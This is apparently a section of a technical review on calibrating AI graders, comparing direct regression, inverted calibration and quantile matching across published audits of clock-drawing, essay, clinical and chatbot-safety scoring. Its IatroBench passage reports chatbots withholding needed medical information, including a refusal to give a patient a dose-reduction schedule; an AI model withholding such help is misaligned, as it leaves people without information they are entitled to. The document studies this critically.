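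When the researchers accounted for country, survey year and whether a place was urban, Tweedie's correction removed the shrinkage but lowered the total error only in comparisons with more than 200 places near projects. They suggest that the correction adds noise, which outweighs its benefit in smaller comparisons.

The same thing could happen when a developer compares two chatbots, if the grader favours one chatbot's style. The developer can check for this by having experts label some outputs from each chatbot, then comparing the gap between the chatbots in the expert labels with the gap in the calibrated grades.

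### Comparing two chatbots

If the grader's errors do not depend on which chatbot produced the output, inverted calibration estimates the size of a gap between chatbots better than direct regression does, provided that the developer has enough outputs. Suppose one chatbot's outputs are on average 0.2 standard deviations more severe than another's, and the grader's correlation is 0.7. With one calibration line for both chatbots, direct regression gives an average gap of 0.10. Inverted calibration gives 0.20, but with twice as much random error. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated gap.

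| Outputs scored per chatbot | Direct regression | Inverted calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With 100 outputs per chatbot, direct regression is more accurate despite the shrinkage. From about 400 outputs, inverted calibration is more accurate, and its error keeps falling. The error of direct regression never falls below 0.10, because scoring more outputs does not reduce the shrinkage. If the gap were larger, inverted calibration would need fewer outputs to become the more accurate method.

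The developer is equally likely to detect the gap with either method, because each method multiplies both the difference in average scores and its random error by the same constant. With 1,000 outputs per chatbot, the estimated gap is about three times its standard error under either method. However, direct regression would give an estimate of about half the true gap.

These figures assume that the developer knows the calibration line exactly. Jensen and Ramirez point out that calibrated values are not independent, whichever method produced them. An error in the line affects every output, so it does not average out. With 400 random labels, the slope in the example has a standard error of about 5%, which adds an error of about 0.01 to a gap of 0.2, no matter how many outputs the grader scores. A standard test that treats the calibrated values as independent measurements leaves this error out.

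### Good predictions in the ordinary range

Even data with known true values may not show which method to trust for extreme cases. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* tests models against summer temperatures measured from 1913 to 1995. Each half of the measurements was withheld in turn and predicted from the tree rings. All the models checked tended to predict cold summers as too warm and warm summers as too cold, which is shrinkage toward the calibration average. The models otherwise differed little in how well they predicted.

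But two of those models' estimates differed by more than 4 °C for 1600 to 1650, the coldest part of the reconstruction. One model assumed, as direct regression does, that temperatures in every century varied around the same average. The other let the average change smoothly over time, and it produced a long period too cold for the trees to have survived. Nearly all climate reconstructions use direct regression or something similar, so their estimates are pulled toward recent temperatures, as the first model's are.

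The researchers tried to correct the implausible cold with outside knowledge. They first used a prior that gave a summer below 4 °C only a 1% chance, but the tree-ring data outweighed it and the estimates barely changed. They then changed the model so that trees stop growing below 4 °C. This kept the estimated temperatures in a plausible range and weakened the estimated long-term warming trend. The models agreed fairly well on which periods were warmer or colder, but disagreed on the size of the differences.

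A developer who tests a calibration on held-out labels from ordinary traffic has the same problem, because those labels will probably include no severe outputs. Two conversions could do equally well on those labels but give very different severities for the worst output in 100,000.

The ring widths did help to distinguish the models. In the models that assumed a constant average temperature, the differences between the actual and predicted ring widths followed a pattern over time, which suggests that the average was not constant. The models that let the average change showed no obvious pattern. A developer can make a similar check without more expert labels by comparing the grader's scores in the calibration sample with its scores in current traffic. If the calibration sample was random and high scores are now much more common, either the outputs or the grader has changed, and the old average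 is no longer a safe value to shrink toward.

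## How AI graders score the extremes

An AI grader may avoid the ends of the scale even before calibration, as human raters often do. This habit is called central tendency, and it differs from shrinkage, which comes from the regression. Suppose a grader moved every score halfway toward 5, turning a 9 into a 7 and a 1 into a 3, and made no other errors. Its correlation with the experts would still be 1, and direct regression and inverted calibration would both restore the correct scores. Calibration can't recover differences in severity when compression gives different outputs the same score.

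An audit of the extremes has to measure how far the scores move toward the middle and whether the grader still rates the worst outputs as worse than moderately bad ones.

### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a poor drawing can be a sign of cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings from a US study of people aged 65 and over. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and each drawing already had a human score. The researchers took 100 drawings at each level except 0, where their test set had only 97.

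GPT-5 did best of the four. It came within one level of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but it did much worse at the ends of the scale.

| Human score | Drawings | GPT-5 gave the same score | GPT-5 was one level nearer the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 34 | 57 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 | 60 |

Gemini gave a 5 to only three of the 100 best drawings.

GPT-5's errors at the two ends have different explanations. It gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings with a human score of 0, but to only two of the 100 with a human score of 1. It could evidently recognise many of the worst drawings, but it called fewer drawings unrecognisable than the human raters did. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings with a human score of 5 and to 26 of those with a human score of 4. Zhang and colleagues take the 26 as evidence that GPT-5 can give top scores but uses them too sparingly. But a grader that recognised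 the best drawings and merely set a high bar for a 5 should still have given more 5s to the 5s than to the 4s. These numbers fit better with a grader that can't tell a 4 from a 5, or with human scores that don't separate the two reliably, and calibration can't fix either problem.

How much this matters depends on the cutoff. The researchers count a score of 3 or below, in the middle of the scale, as a sign of impairment, which covers 397 of the 597 drawings. GPT-5's published error rates imply that it put about 387 drawings in that range. This is close to the correct count because GPT-5 flagged nearly as many healthy drawings as it missed impaired ones. Gemini's error rates imply about 537. Although GPT-5's count was close at this cutoff, it found only about a third of the drawings at the very bottom of the scale.

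Some movement toward the middle is unavoidable, since a grader that misjudges a 0 can only score it too high. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues also trained an image-recognition model on drawings from the same study and compared it with the same human scores on the same bounded scale. It erred toward the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The slope of model scores against human scores was 0.049 lower for GPT-5 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096), so GPT-5 compresses scores more than the trained model, but on average only slightly. The trained model had also learned from thousands of examples how the human raters separated the levels. GPT-5 had only a short description of each level, so it may have applied the rubric differently.

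The researchers then changed GPT-5's prompt to see whether the effect went away. One version added 30 example drawings with their scores, five per level. Another removed all medical terms, in case they were making the model cautious.

| Prompt | Average error, in levels | Correct among the 0s | Correct among the 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
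| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled accuracy on the best drawings, which suggests that GPT-5 had partly been using the wrong standard for a 5. They barely improved accuracy on the worst drawings, which matter most for screening. Removing the medical terms made the scoring worse overall. GPT-5 also scored 386 drawings from a Thai clinic and again placed the extremes too close to the middle of the scale. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this tendency comes from the models rather than the prompt, and suggest that models may acquire it from training on human preferences. They did not test that explanation, and they left recalibration to future work.

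### Essays and the noisy-label trap

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found what looks like much stronger compression. Twelve AI graders from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Students wrote the essays as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and evaluators on essay-correction websites scored them from 0 to 1,000. On average, the AI graders scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low.

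The lopsidedness comes from the graders' general strictness. Eleven of the 12 were stricter than the human evaluators, and the average grader scored essays 88 points too low. With that 88-point gap removed, the graders scored the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 points too low.

Human scores also contain errors, so grouping outputs by their human scores makes even an unbiased grader seem to pull extreme scores toward the average. Suppose expert severity labels average 2 and have a reliability of 0.8. The outputs that an expert labels 7 include some 8s that the expert underrated and more 6s that the expert overrated, because 6s are more common. The average true severity of these outputs is 2 + 0.8 × (7 − 2) = 6. A grader that is right on average will give them an average of 6, and will seem to underrate them by a point.

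A second expert, whose errors are independent of the first expert's, also gives these outputs an average of 6, so the apparent shrinkage disappears when the grader is compared with the second expert. The table also includes a grader that actually shrinks scores, moving every output halfway toward 2.

| First expert's label | Second expert's average | Fair grader's average | Compressing grader's average |
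|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The fair grader matches the second expert on every row, while the compressing grader is still two points too low on the last one.

Some of the apparent compression in the Portuguese essays may come from noise in the human scores. Sunkavalli's figures imply that those scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. If they followed a bell curve, the averages for the strongest and weakest fifths were about 500 points apart. The AI graders brought those averages 278 points closer together. In a set of English essays that Sunkavalli also used, the correlation between two trained raters ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. If the Portuguese scores were about as reliable, even a fair grader would have brought the two groups 116 to 192 points closer, which is 40% to 70% of the apparent compression. Sunkavalli therefore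 treats the Portuguese figures as upper bounds.

The same objection applies to the clock drawings, because human raters rarely gave a 0. The test set held about a fifth of the study's 63,351 drawings, so the 97 zeros made up less than 1% of it. If the raters had mistakenly given a 0 to one in 400 of the other drawings, about a third of the zeros would be mistakes. But random mistakes would have affected the trained model too, so they don't easily explain why GPT-5 compressed the scores more than that model did.

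### What survived the second-rater check

Sunkavalli had no second human score for the Portuguese essays and so ran the check on the English ones, 1,400 American school essays in four sets of 350. Two trained raters had scored each essay independently. The check covered eleven of the AI graders because the provider had withdrawn the twelfth. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and then measured how far each AI grader's scores were from the second rater's. If a grader compresses the scale, it should become harsher, relative to the second rater, as the essays improve.

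| Essay set | AI graders' average score compared with the human raters' | Change as essays improve | Median slope, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% of the scale lower | All 11 graders become harsher | −14% |
| 2 | 14% lower | No compression | |
| 7 | 31% lower | All 11 graders become harsher | −27% |
| 8 | 8% lower | Graders become more lenient | +8% |

Compression survived in two sets, disappeared in a third and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long stories. As a control, Sunkavalli put the first rater in the AI grader's place. In the two sets with compression, the first rater's slope was positive, while the AI graders' slopes were negative. The first rater's own errors would produce a positive slope, since Sunkavalli also used that rater's scores for the sorting. The control therefore confirms that the labels were noisy, but it adds little to the evidence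 for compression.

The second column of the table suggests that strictness could also explain the remaining compression. The two sets with compression are the ones where the AI graders were strictest. In set 1, which has a scale of 1 to 6, they averaged about 1.2 points below the human raters. They could take 1.2 points off a good essay but not off an essay that deserved a 1, so strictness alone would make them look harsher toward good essays. With only four sets, the match could be a coincidence. But a developer who finds compression should check whether the end of the scale is limiting the grader's scores before concluding that the grader avoids extremes.

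The check also can't remove errors that both raters share. If both overrate weak essays with neat paragraphs, a grader that ignores paragraphing will still look too harsh.

### Recalibrating the essay graders

Sunkavalli tested three ways to recalibrate the graders on the Portuguese essays, fitting each on 100 essays with human scores and testing it on 400 others, with 200 random splits. The first adds or subtracts a constant so that the averages match. The second fits a straight line, and the third matches percentiles, which is a form of distribution matching.

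The table averages the typical (root-mean-square) error over all the graders. The other columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap graders, with a pass mark of 600.

| Calibration | Typical error, in points | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed | Error in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% | −55 points |
| Constant | 160 | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
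| Straight line | 154 | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Matched percentiles | 178 | 14% | 14% | 0 |

Correcting the average brings most of the benefit and requires few labels. With only ten human-scored essays, the constant correction reduces the typical error to 167 points.

Sunkavalli attributes the larger error of percentile matching to overfitting, meaning that the method fits chance features of the 100 essays. The bell-curve formulas account for the error without any overfitting. The graders' correlations with the human scores averaged about 0.515. With that correlation and a standard deviation of 180 points, the formula for distribution matching gives an error of 177 points, almost exactly what Sunkavalli found. The extra error comes from restoring the spread, so more labels would not remove it.

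The same formulas give an error of 154 points for direct regression, which matches the straight-line method. Sunkavalli calls that method "linear equating", which usually means matching the mean and standard deviation, but its error is that of a regression. Inverted calibration was not tested, but by the formula its error would be about 300 points, far more than the raw scores' 191. Even the raw scores were less accurate than giving every essay the average human score, which would have an error of 180.

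The methods rank differently on the pass rate. Percentile matching gets it exactly right for Nova Lite, because the essays it wrongly fails and wrongly passes cancel out. The other two methods pass too many essays. Most of the essays deserve to pass, so estimates that lie too close to the average put some failing essays above the pass mark. This matches the pattern in the bell-curve example, now with real essays and a real grader. The errors in the pass rate are small only because the pass mark is in a crowded part of the scale, and they would be much worse at a cutoff for rare cases.

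No method made the grader good at judging individual essays. After the best calibrations, 26% of all essays were still wrongly passed or failed, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the graders should make pass-or-fail decisions alone. In the first set of English essays, measured against the second rater's scores, the median AI grader wrongly failed 66% of all essays before calibration, while the first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

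A calibration can also go out of date. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the average score for the same Portuguese essays fell by 133 points. A developer who kept the old calibration would mistake this for a large decline in quality. Sunkavalli studied five version changes and found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of them. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

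### Two graders with different rubrics

In a third audit, an AI grader seems to have missed nearly all the harm it was meant to find. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether chatbots harm patients by leaving out information the patients need. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 clinical scenarios and collected responses from six models. Two AI graders scored the responses for omission harm, from 0 (the user has a workable way forward) to 4 (the chatbot refuses to engage at all). Gemini 3 Flash was the cheap grader. Claude Opus 4.6 did a slower "structured evaluation", checking each response against a list of six to eight critical actions for that scenario.

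Opus and Flash scored the same 767 responses. Of the 551 that Opus scored 1 or higher, Flash gave 477 (86.6%) a 0. The average score was 1.06 from Opus and 0.15 from Flash. Even among the responses that Opus scored 2, Flash's most common score was 0.

Opus is another AI grader, so its scores can't establish that this is extreme compression, as expert labels could. The human evidence favours Flash. Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 responses using Flash's rubric. Gringras measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians' agreement with Flash was 0.57 and 0.75, and with each other it was 0.58. Opus's structured evaluation had covered only seven of these responses, for which the average score was 1.43 from Opus, 0.29 from Flash, and 0.14 and 0 from the physicians. Gringras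 had planned to check the structured evaluation itself against physicians but did not.

Much of the disagreement comes from the rubrics. Flash's rubric limits the score to 1 if the response offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward", and the structured evaluation has no such limit. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative Xanax left, can't get another prescription for weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule, but it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription. Flash and both physicians scored such refusals as 0, while the structured evaluation scored five of them as 2. Calibrating Flash against those physicians' scores wouldn't change its scores here, because they already agree, so the developer first has to decide whether a referral is good enough.

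The rubrics explain only part of the difference in scores. When other models used Flash's rubric on samples of the responses, Opus still scored omission harm 0.50 points higher than Flash on average, and GPT-5.2 scored it 0.31 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro's average was nearly the same as that of Flash, which is made by the same company.

The choice of grader also changed how the chatbots compared. Gringras wrote many scenarios in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor, to see whether chatbots withhold more from patients. The gap in omission harm between patients and doctors was 0.65 for Claude Opus and 0.38 for Meta's Llama 4 in the structured evaluation, but 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Llama 4 when Flash was the grader. A single straight calibration line for both chatbots could not reconcile these results, because it would multiply both gaps by the same number. Opus also graded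 its own responses in the structured evaluation, which is a reason to be wary of the 0.65.

### Validation on small expert samples

A developer who adopts a grader from a published evaluation has to rely on the validation that came with it. A single agreement figure can look good even if the grader fails on nearly every severe case.

The RAND study by Dev and colleagues compares graders by their mean absolute error, the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale. Its largest test used 596 responses from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help. The best grader, GPT-4.1, had an error of 0.098 (95% interval 0.081 to 0.115). If one response in 100 were severe and the grader underrated each of these by half the scale, that would add only 0.005 to the error, too little to notice within such an interval.

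Three people graded each HarmBench response from 0 to 1, and Dev and colleagues added up the grades. A 3, the top score, therefore means that all three agreed that the chatbot had done what the request asked, not that the result was especially dangerous.

*Skewed Score*, the framework from the UK AI Security Institute, could detect compression, but not in its simplest form. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the framework with simulated data in which a fictional researcher and an autograder each score 100 answers from 1 to 10. The first model assumes each answer has a position on a hidden quality scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten scores. One term shifts all the autograder's scores up or down relative to the researcher's.

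That term measures average strictness, so for the Portuguese essays it would show that the graders were too strict overall, but not that they were too generous to the weakest essays. If a grader overrated mild outputs and underrated severe ones by the same amount, the errors could cancel out and leave the term close to zero. The framework also allows the difference between graders to vary from item to item, which would reveal such a pattern given enough severe items. But when severe outputs are rare, a random sample of 100 will usually contain none. A developer who sorted the items by the same expert's scores would also mistake some of the noise in those scores for shrinkage by the grader.

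A validation can also merge severity levels whose differences matter. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots as mental health counsellors, with another AI model playing a client who tries to draw out harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini graded the severity of each conversation from 1 to 5. Any score of 2 or more counted as a failure, although the grader's instructions describe a 2 as "minimal concern". By this measure, the chatbots failed in 91% to nearly 100% of cases.

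To validate the grader, two experts judged 100 conversations as harmful or not harmful, so their verdicts can't show whether the grader distinguishes a score of 2 from a 5. The grader agreed with the first expert on 87% of the conversations and with the second on 80%, excluding those where the expert was neutral. The corresponding kappas, without partial credit, were only 0.33 and 0.39.

Kappa is much lower than the percentage agreement because both experts called most of the conversations harmful, so a grader that also did so would often agree with them by chance. The published percentages are enough to work out the underlying counts:

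| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a clear verdict | 91 | 90 |
| Harmful, according to the expert | 82 | 67 |
| Harmful ones that the grader caught | 75 | 63 |
| Not harmful, according to the expert | 9 | 23 |
| Harmless ones that the grader called harmful | 5 | 14 |

The grader flagged more than 90% of the harmful conversations but also more than half of the harmless ones. Labeling every conversation harmful would have matched the first expert's labels 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the grader.

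False alarms are a particular problem for this evaluation because it searches for failures. If a conversation scores below 2, the program revises the client's approach and tries again, up to five times, stopping once the grader reports harm. A grader with a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless conversation would have a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five independent tries. The search therefore tends to collect conversations that the grader overrates. A second AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of the same replies, depending on the chatbot.

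The next table compares what these audits and validations can show about the extremes.

| Work | Outputs with human scores | Main measures | Evidence about the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 597 drawings | Average error, share within one level | Accuracy at each level, with 97 drawings at 0 and 100 at 5 |
| Sunkavalli | 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays | Correlation, typical error | Error for each fifth of the essays, and a second-rater check |
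| Gringras | 100 responses | Weighted kappa | At most 17 responses could have scored 3 or 4 from either physician |
| Dev and colleagues | 235 essays, 596 chatbot responses, 48 biology answers, 70 agent runs | Mean absolute error | The main results combine all score levels |
| Dubois and colleagues | None (100 simulated answers) | Difference between graders | Depends on the terms in the model |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 conversations | Percentage agreement, kappa | Experts did not grade severity |

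The limit of 17 for Gringras's sample follows from the physicians' average scores of 0.53 and 0.42. A hundred responses averaging 0.53 total 53 points, enough for 17 scores of 3 if the rest score close to 0.

Of these six, the clock study gives the most direct measurement at the extremes, but even its estimate is rough. The 95% interval for GPT-5's accuracy on the worst drawings, of which there were 97, runs from about 26% to 45%. The researchers found that many only because human raters had already scored tens of thousands of drawings. A developer whose chatbot produces one severe output in 1,000 would need experts to label about 97,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 97 severe ones.

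## Tests of recalibration on AI graders

In Sunkavalli's test on Portuguese essays, correcting the average produced most of the gain in accuracy, but only percentile matching got the pass rate right. Other researchers have recalibrated AI graders on office tasks, hospital diagnoses and chatbot replies. They also corrected the average easily but found it harder to restore the spread of scores. There is little evidence about the rarest scores.

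### Workers' ratings of AI responses

*Right Order, Wrong Scale*, by Harry Lyu and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduces O\*NET-BENCH, a set of tests that uses an existing survey in which American workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. A rating of 1 means the response needs complete rework, and 9 means it is of superior quality and needs no edits. Lyu and Thompson count 7 or more as acceptable. They compared 4,501 of the workers' ratings with scores from 33 grader configurations, which differed in model, prompt or training.

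The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses. The graders' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3, which gave nearly every response the same score. Of the 33 graders, 29 were stricter than the workers on average. One version of GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the workers' average score, at 0.12 points above it, but accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores bunched near the cutoff.

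Lyu and Thompson then tried several corrections. They fitted each one on four-fifths of the ratings and tested it on the remaining fifth, holding out a different fifth each time until they had tested it on every rating. The table covers the 32 graders that scored nearly all the responses.

| Correction | Median error in the average rating | Median error in the acceptance share | Largest error in the acceptance share |
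|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 points | 24.0 percentage points | 58.1 |
| Adding a constant | 0.002 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Straight line | 0.001 | 11.6 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.001 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic calibration of the acceptance probability | | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| A constant, ignoring the grader | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Isotonic calibration brought every grader's average score to within 0.003 points of the workers' average. But when Lyu and Thompson calculated the acceptance share by counting calibrated scores of 7 or more, it was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. The largest error, 39.6 percentage points, must be an underestimate, because accepting everything would make the share only 38.9 percentage points too high.

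These counts are wrong because the calibrated scores vary much less than the workers' ratings. Even the best grader's calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in the ratings, which implies a correlation of about 0.29. By the bell-curve formulas, those scores have a standard deviation of 0.57 points, compared with 1.94 for the ratings. They cluster around the workers' average of 6.97, just below the cutoff of 7, so about 48% of them reach it. That is 13 percentage points too low, close to the median error in the table.

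Shrinkage can make the number of passing cases too high or too low. In the essay study, the pass mark was below the average, so too many essays passed on the shrunken estimates. Here, an evaluator might reasonably lower the cutoff for calibrated scores to 6.5, since 6.5 rounds up to 7. About 80% of the responses would then count as acceptable, which is 18 percentage points too many.

Inverted calibration would hardly have changed the count at a cutoff of 7, because the direct and inverted lines cross at the average, which is almost exactly 7. The inverted estimates would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, which puts more than half of them outside the 1-to-9 scale, but about 50% would still be above 7.

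O\*NET-BENCH therefore doesn't show which method to use for rare cases. Suppose a grader had the same correlation of 0.29 and a category made up 0.1% of outputs. Assuming a bell curve, direct regression would find almost none of the outputs in that category, while inverted calibration would put 18% of all outputs in it, 184 times the true share.

### A constant did as well as the graders

The method in the fifth row of the table estimates the probability that a worker would accept a response with a given score, then averages these probabilities across responses. This gives the right share because the average of correct probabilities equals the overall rate. The method in the last row is equally accurate, though it gives every response the same probability, the acceptance rate in the ratings used for fitting. Lyu and Thompson conclude that an accurate overall share is no evidence that a grader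 contributes useful information.

The errors are also near zero partly because of how the test is designed. Each constant comes from four-fifths of the ratings, and every rating counts equally over the five rotations, so the five constants average out to almost exactly the true share, however far off each one is. A developer with 400 random labels should expect a typical error of about 2.4 percentage points in a share of 61.1%, even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated on those labels.

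If a new chatbot's responses were much worse, the constant would still give 61.1%, whereas a useful grader's scores would fall. This test can't reveal that weakness of the constant, because the ratings used for fitting and testing came from the same mix of chatbots and occupations.

Comparing occupations is a more favorable test of the graders. Workers accepted more than half of the sampled responses in 68.7% of the 307 occupations. Before calibration, GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations, compared with 31.3% for a rule that calls every occupation acceptable. The workers' majorities are uncertain because each occupation had only about 15 ratings.

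Noise in the ratings also affects the 8.5% figure. Only one worker rated each response, so nobody can tell how much of the unexplained variance is grader error and how much is disagreement between workers.

### The right overall spread, the wrong differences

Restoring the overall spread of scores doesn't necessarily restore the differences between groups. Lyu and Thompson trained a version of the Qwen model on the workers' ratings. They had it score responses one at a time, then score all the responses to a task together, with a worked example provided. With the second method, the rank correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but the correlation with the workers' average rating for each occupation fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

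The researchers then matched both sets of scores to the workers' overall mean and standard deviation. After matching, the task averages varied 1.11 times as much as the workers' when responses were scored separately, and 0.71 times as much when they were scored together. A model given several responses at once can rank them against each other without rating the quality of the whole set, and matching the overall spread can't restore that missing information.

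A developer who picked the grader with the best calibrated predictions would have chosen scoring together, which explained 8.2% of the variance compared with 5.6% for separate scoring, but this would be a poor choice for comparing occupations. With scoring together, this trained model again lost accuracy for groups in a separate set of tasks and workers, while four other models showed no clear change at the group level.

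The top of the scale also remained a problem. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored all 45,796 survey responses and gave a 9 to fewer than 0.05% of them. An isotonic estimate can reach 9 only if every worker in the top block gave a 9, which is very unlikely with correlations this low unless the block is small.

### The hospital jury

Bassett and colleagues scored hospital diagnoses with a jury of three language models that was about one point stricter than the expert panels. Isotonic calibration removed that difference by construction. It also changed how many dangerous diagnoses the study seemed to find.

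The researchers counted how many of each model's diagnoses scored very low, using a cutoff of 2 for the jury's raw scores and 2.5 for the calibrated ones. These are patient-safety scores according to the paper's text, but a composite of safety and diagnostic quality according to the table caption.

| Source of the diagnoses | Average before | Average after | Very low scores before | Very low scores after |
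|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 4.01 | 29 of 288 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 47 of 288 | 4 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.87 | 3.76 | 35 of 195 | 4 |
| Hospital ward | 2.50 | 3.57 | 65 of 300 | 5 |

Across all ten models, the share of very low scores fell from 13% to 1%. Part of the fall is a proper correction, because a jury that is too strict finds too many dangerous diagnoses. But isotonic calibration also pulls estimates toward the average, which can hide diagnoses that the panels would have scored 1 or 2. The true share probably lies between the two figures. This could be checked on the 330 diagnoses that the panels judged, by comparing the number of low panel scores with the number of low calibrated scores.

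Calibration roughly halved the gaps between average scores throughout the range. The gap between GPT-5.1 and Grok fell from 0.42 to 0.21 points, and the gap between Grok and the ward fell from 0.43 to 0.23. Bassett and colleagues attribute the narrower range to the maximum score of 5, but a ceiling should compress the highest scores most. Ordinary shrinkage would produce this roughly even narrowing. The rank correlation between the jury and the panels was 0.68 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.52 for safety, low enough for substantial shrinkage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each average includes diagnoses with scores from across the scale.

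The panels scored 300 diagnoses from 23 models, or about 13 per model, which is too few to show whether the halved gaps are right. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 13 scores has a standard error of nearly 0.3 points, which is larger than the calibrated gap between the best and worst models.

Inverted calibration would have widened the gaps, but the panels' scores may be too noisy for this method. When different experts rescored 30 of the diagnoses for safety, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the first panels' scores. If a panel's score were only that reliable, inverted estimates would lie more than three times too far from the average. But with only 30 diagnoses, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The second group also worked without the patients' records.

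The reference diagnoses also contain errors, which may be most common among the lowest scores. Senior specialists re-examined the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the original panels. Scored against the seniors' diagnoses, the models averaged 2.93 and the original panels 2.57, so mistaken reference diagnoses probably caused some of the models' worst scores. Calibration can't correct these errors, because the jury and the panels scored each model's diagnosis against the same reference.

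### Slopes measured against a stronger model

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, calibrated Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more expensive grader. Both scored chatbot replies on five qualities. Li fitted the calibration on 600 replies and tested it on another 600. Because the reference was another AI model, the results measure how well one model's scores predict another's, and experts might disagree with both.

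The average error on the test replies was close to zero for all five qualities. The slopes in the table are for scores from 0 to 1. The last column is Li's slope divided by the squared correlation, which is the slope that inverted calibration would use.

| Quality | Cheap grader's average error | Correlation | Direct slope | Inverted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
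| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 5.3 |

The choice of method makes a moderate difference for helpfulness, where direct regression gives estimates with 81% of the spread of the stronger model's scores and inverted calibration gives 123%. It makes a much larger difference for verbosity, where the figures are 23% and more than 400%. The grader scores in steps of a quarter of the scale, so inverted calibration would turn a one-step change in verbosity into a change larger than the whole scale.

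Calibration nevertheless cut the typical error for verbosity by 49%. Most of that gain came from correcting the cheap grader's lenient scores by a constant. Li concludes that a developer would need the stronger model because the calibrated verbosity score is close to an average that ignores the reply, which the 49% figure alone does not show.

The stronger model's verbosity scores may also be unreliable. They correlated at only 0.46 with Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores, compared with 0.88 for helpfulness. If 0.46 is treated as the reliability of the reference scores, the correction for noisy labels would reduce the inverted slope from 5.3 to about 2.4. That assumes the two Gemini models make independent errors, which is doubtful for models from the same company.

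Li mainly studies how to detect a change in the grader. When Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt, its average helpfulness score fell by 0.15. To detect such changes, Li has the grader repeatedly rescore 200 replies that already have human labels and tracks the average gap between its scores and those labels. A change that lowered high scores and raised low ones equally would leave that average unchanged, so a developer who reports severe cases should also track the gap for replies with the highest and lowest human labels.

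### Matching the quantiles

*Quantiles, Not Points*, a study by researchers at the freelancing company Upwork, compared 17 calibration methods. Four language models scored items from five datasets on five-point scales, and the researchers tested each method on a held-out 30% of the items. They measured the average absolute error and the distance between the distributions of calibrated and human scores, which is the average number of points the scores would have to move for the two distributions to match.

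The table gives medians across the datasets and models. The published percentage improvements imply the figures for raw scores.

| Method | Average absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Straight-line regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

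Of the three methods, isotonic calibration matched the human scores exactly most often, but its scores were distributed less like the human scores than the raw scores were. It corrected the average but compressed the spread. Only quantile matching brought the distribution clearly closer to the human one. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Inoshita and colleagues on emotion labels, in which isotonic regression matched the human distribution best, so the ranking of methods may depend on the task.

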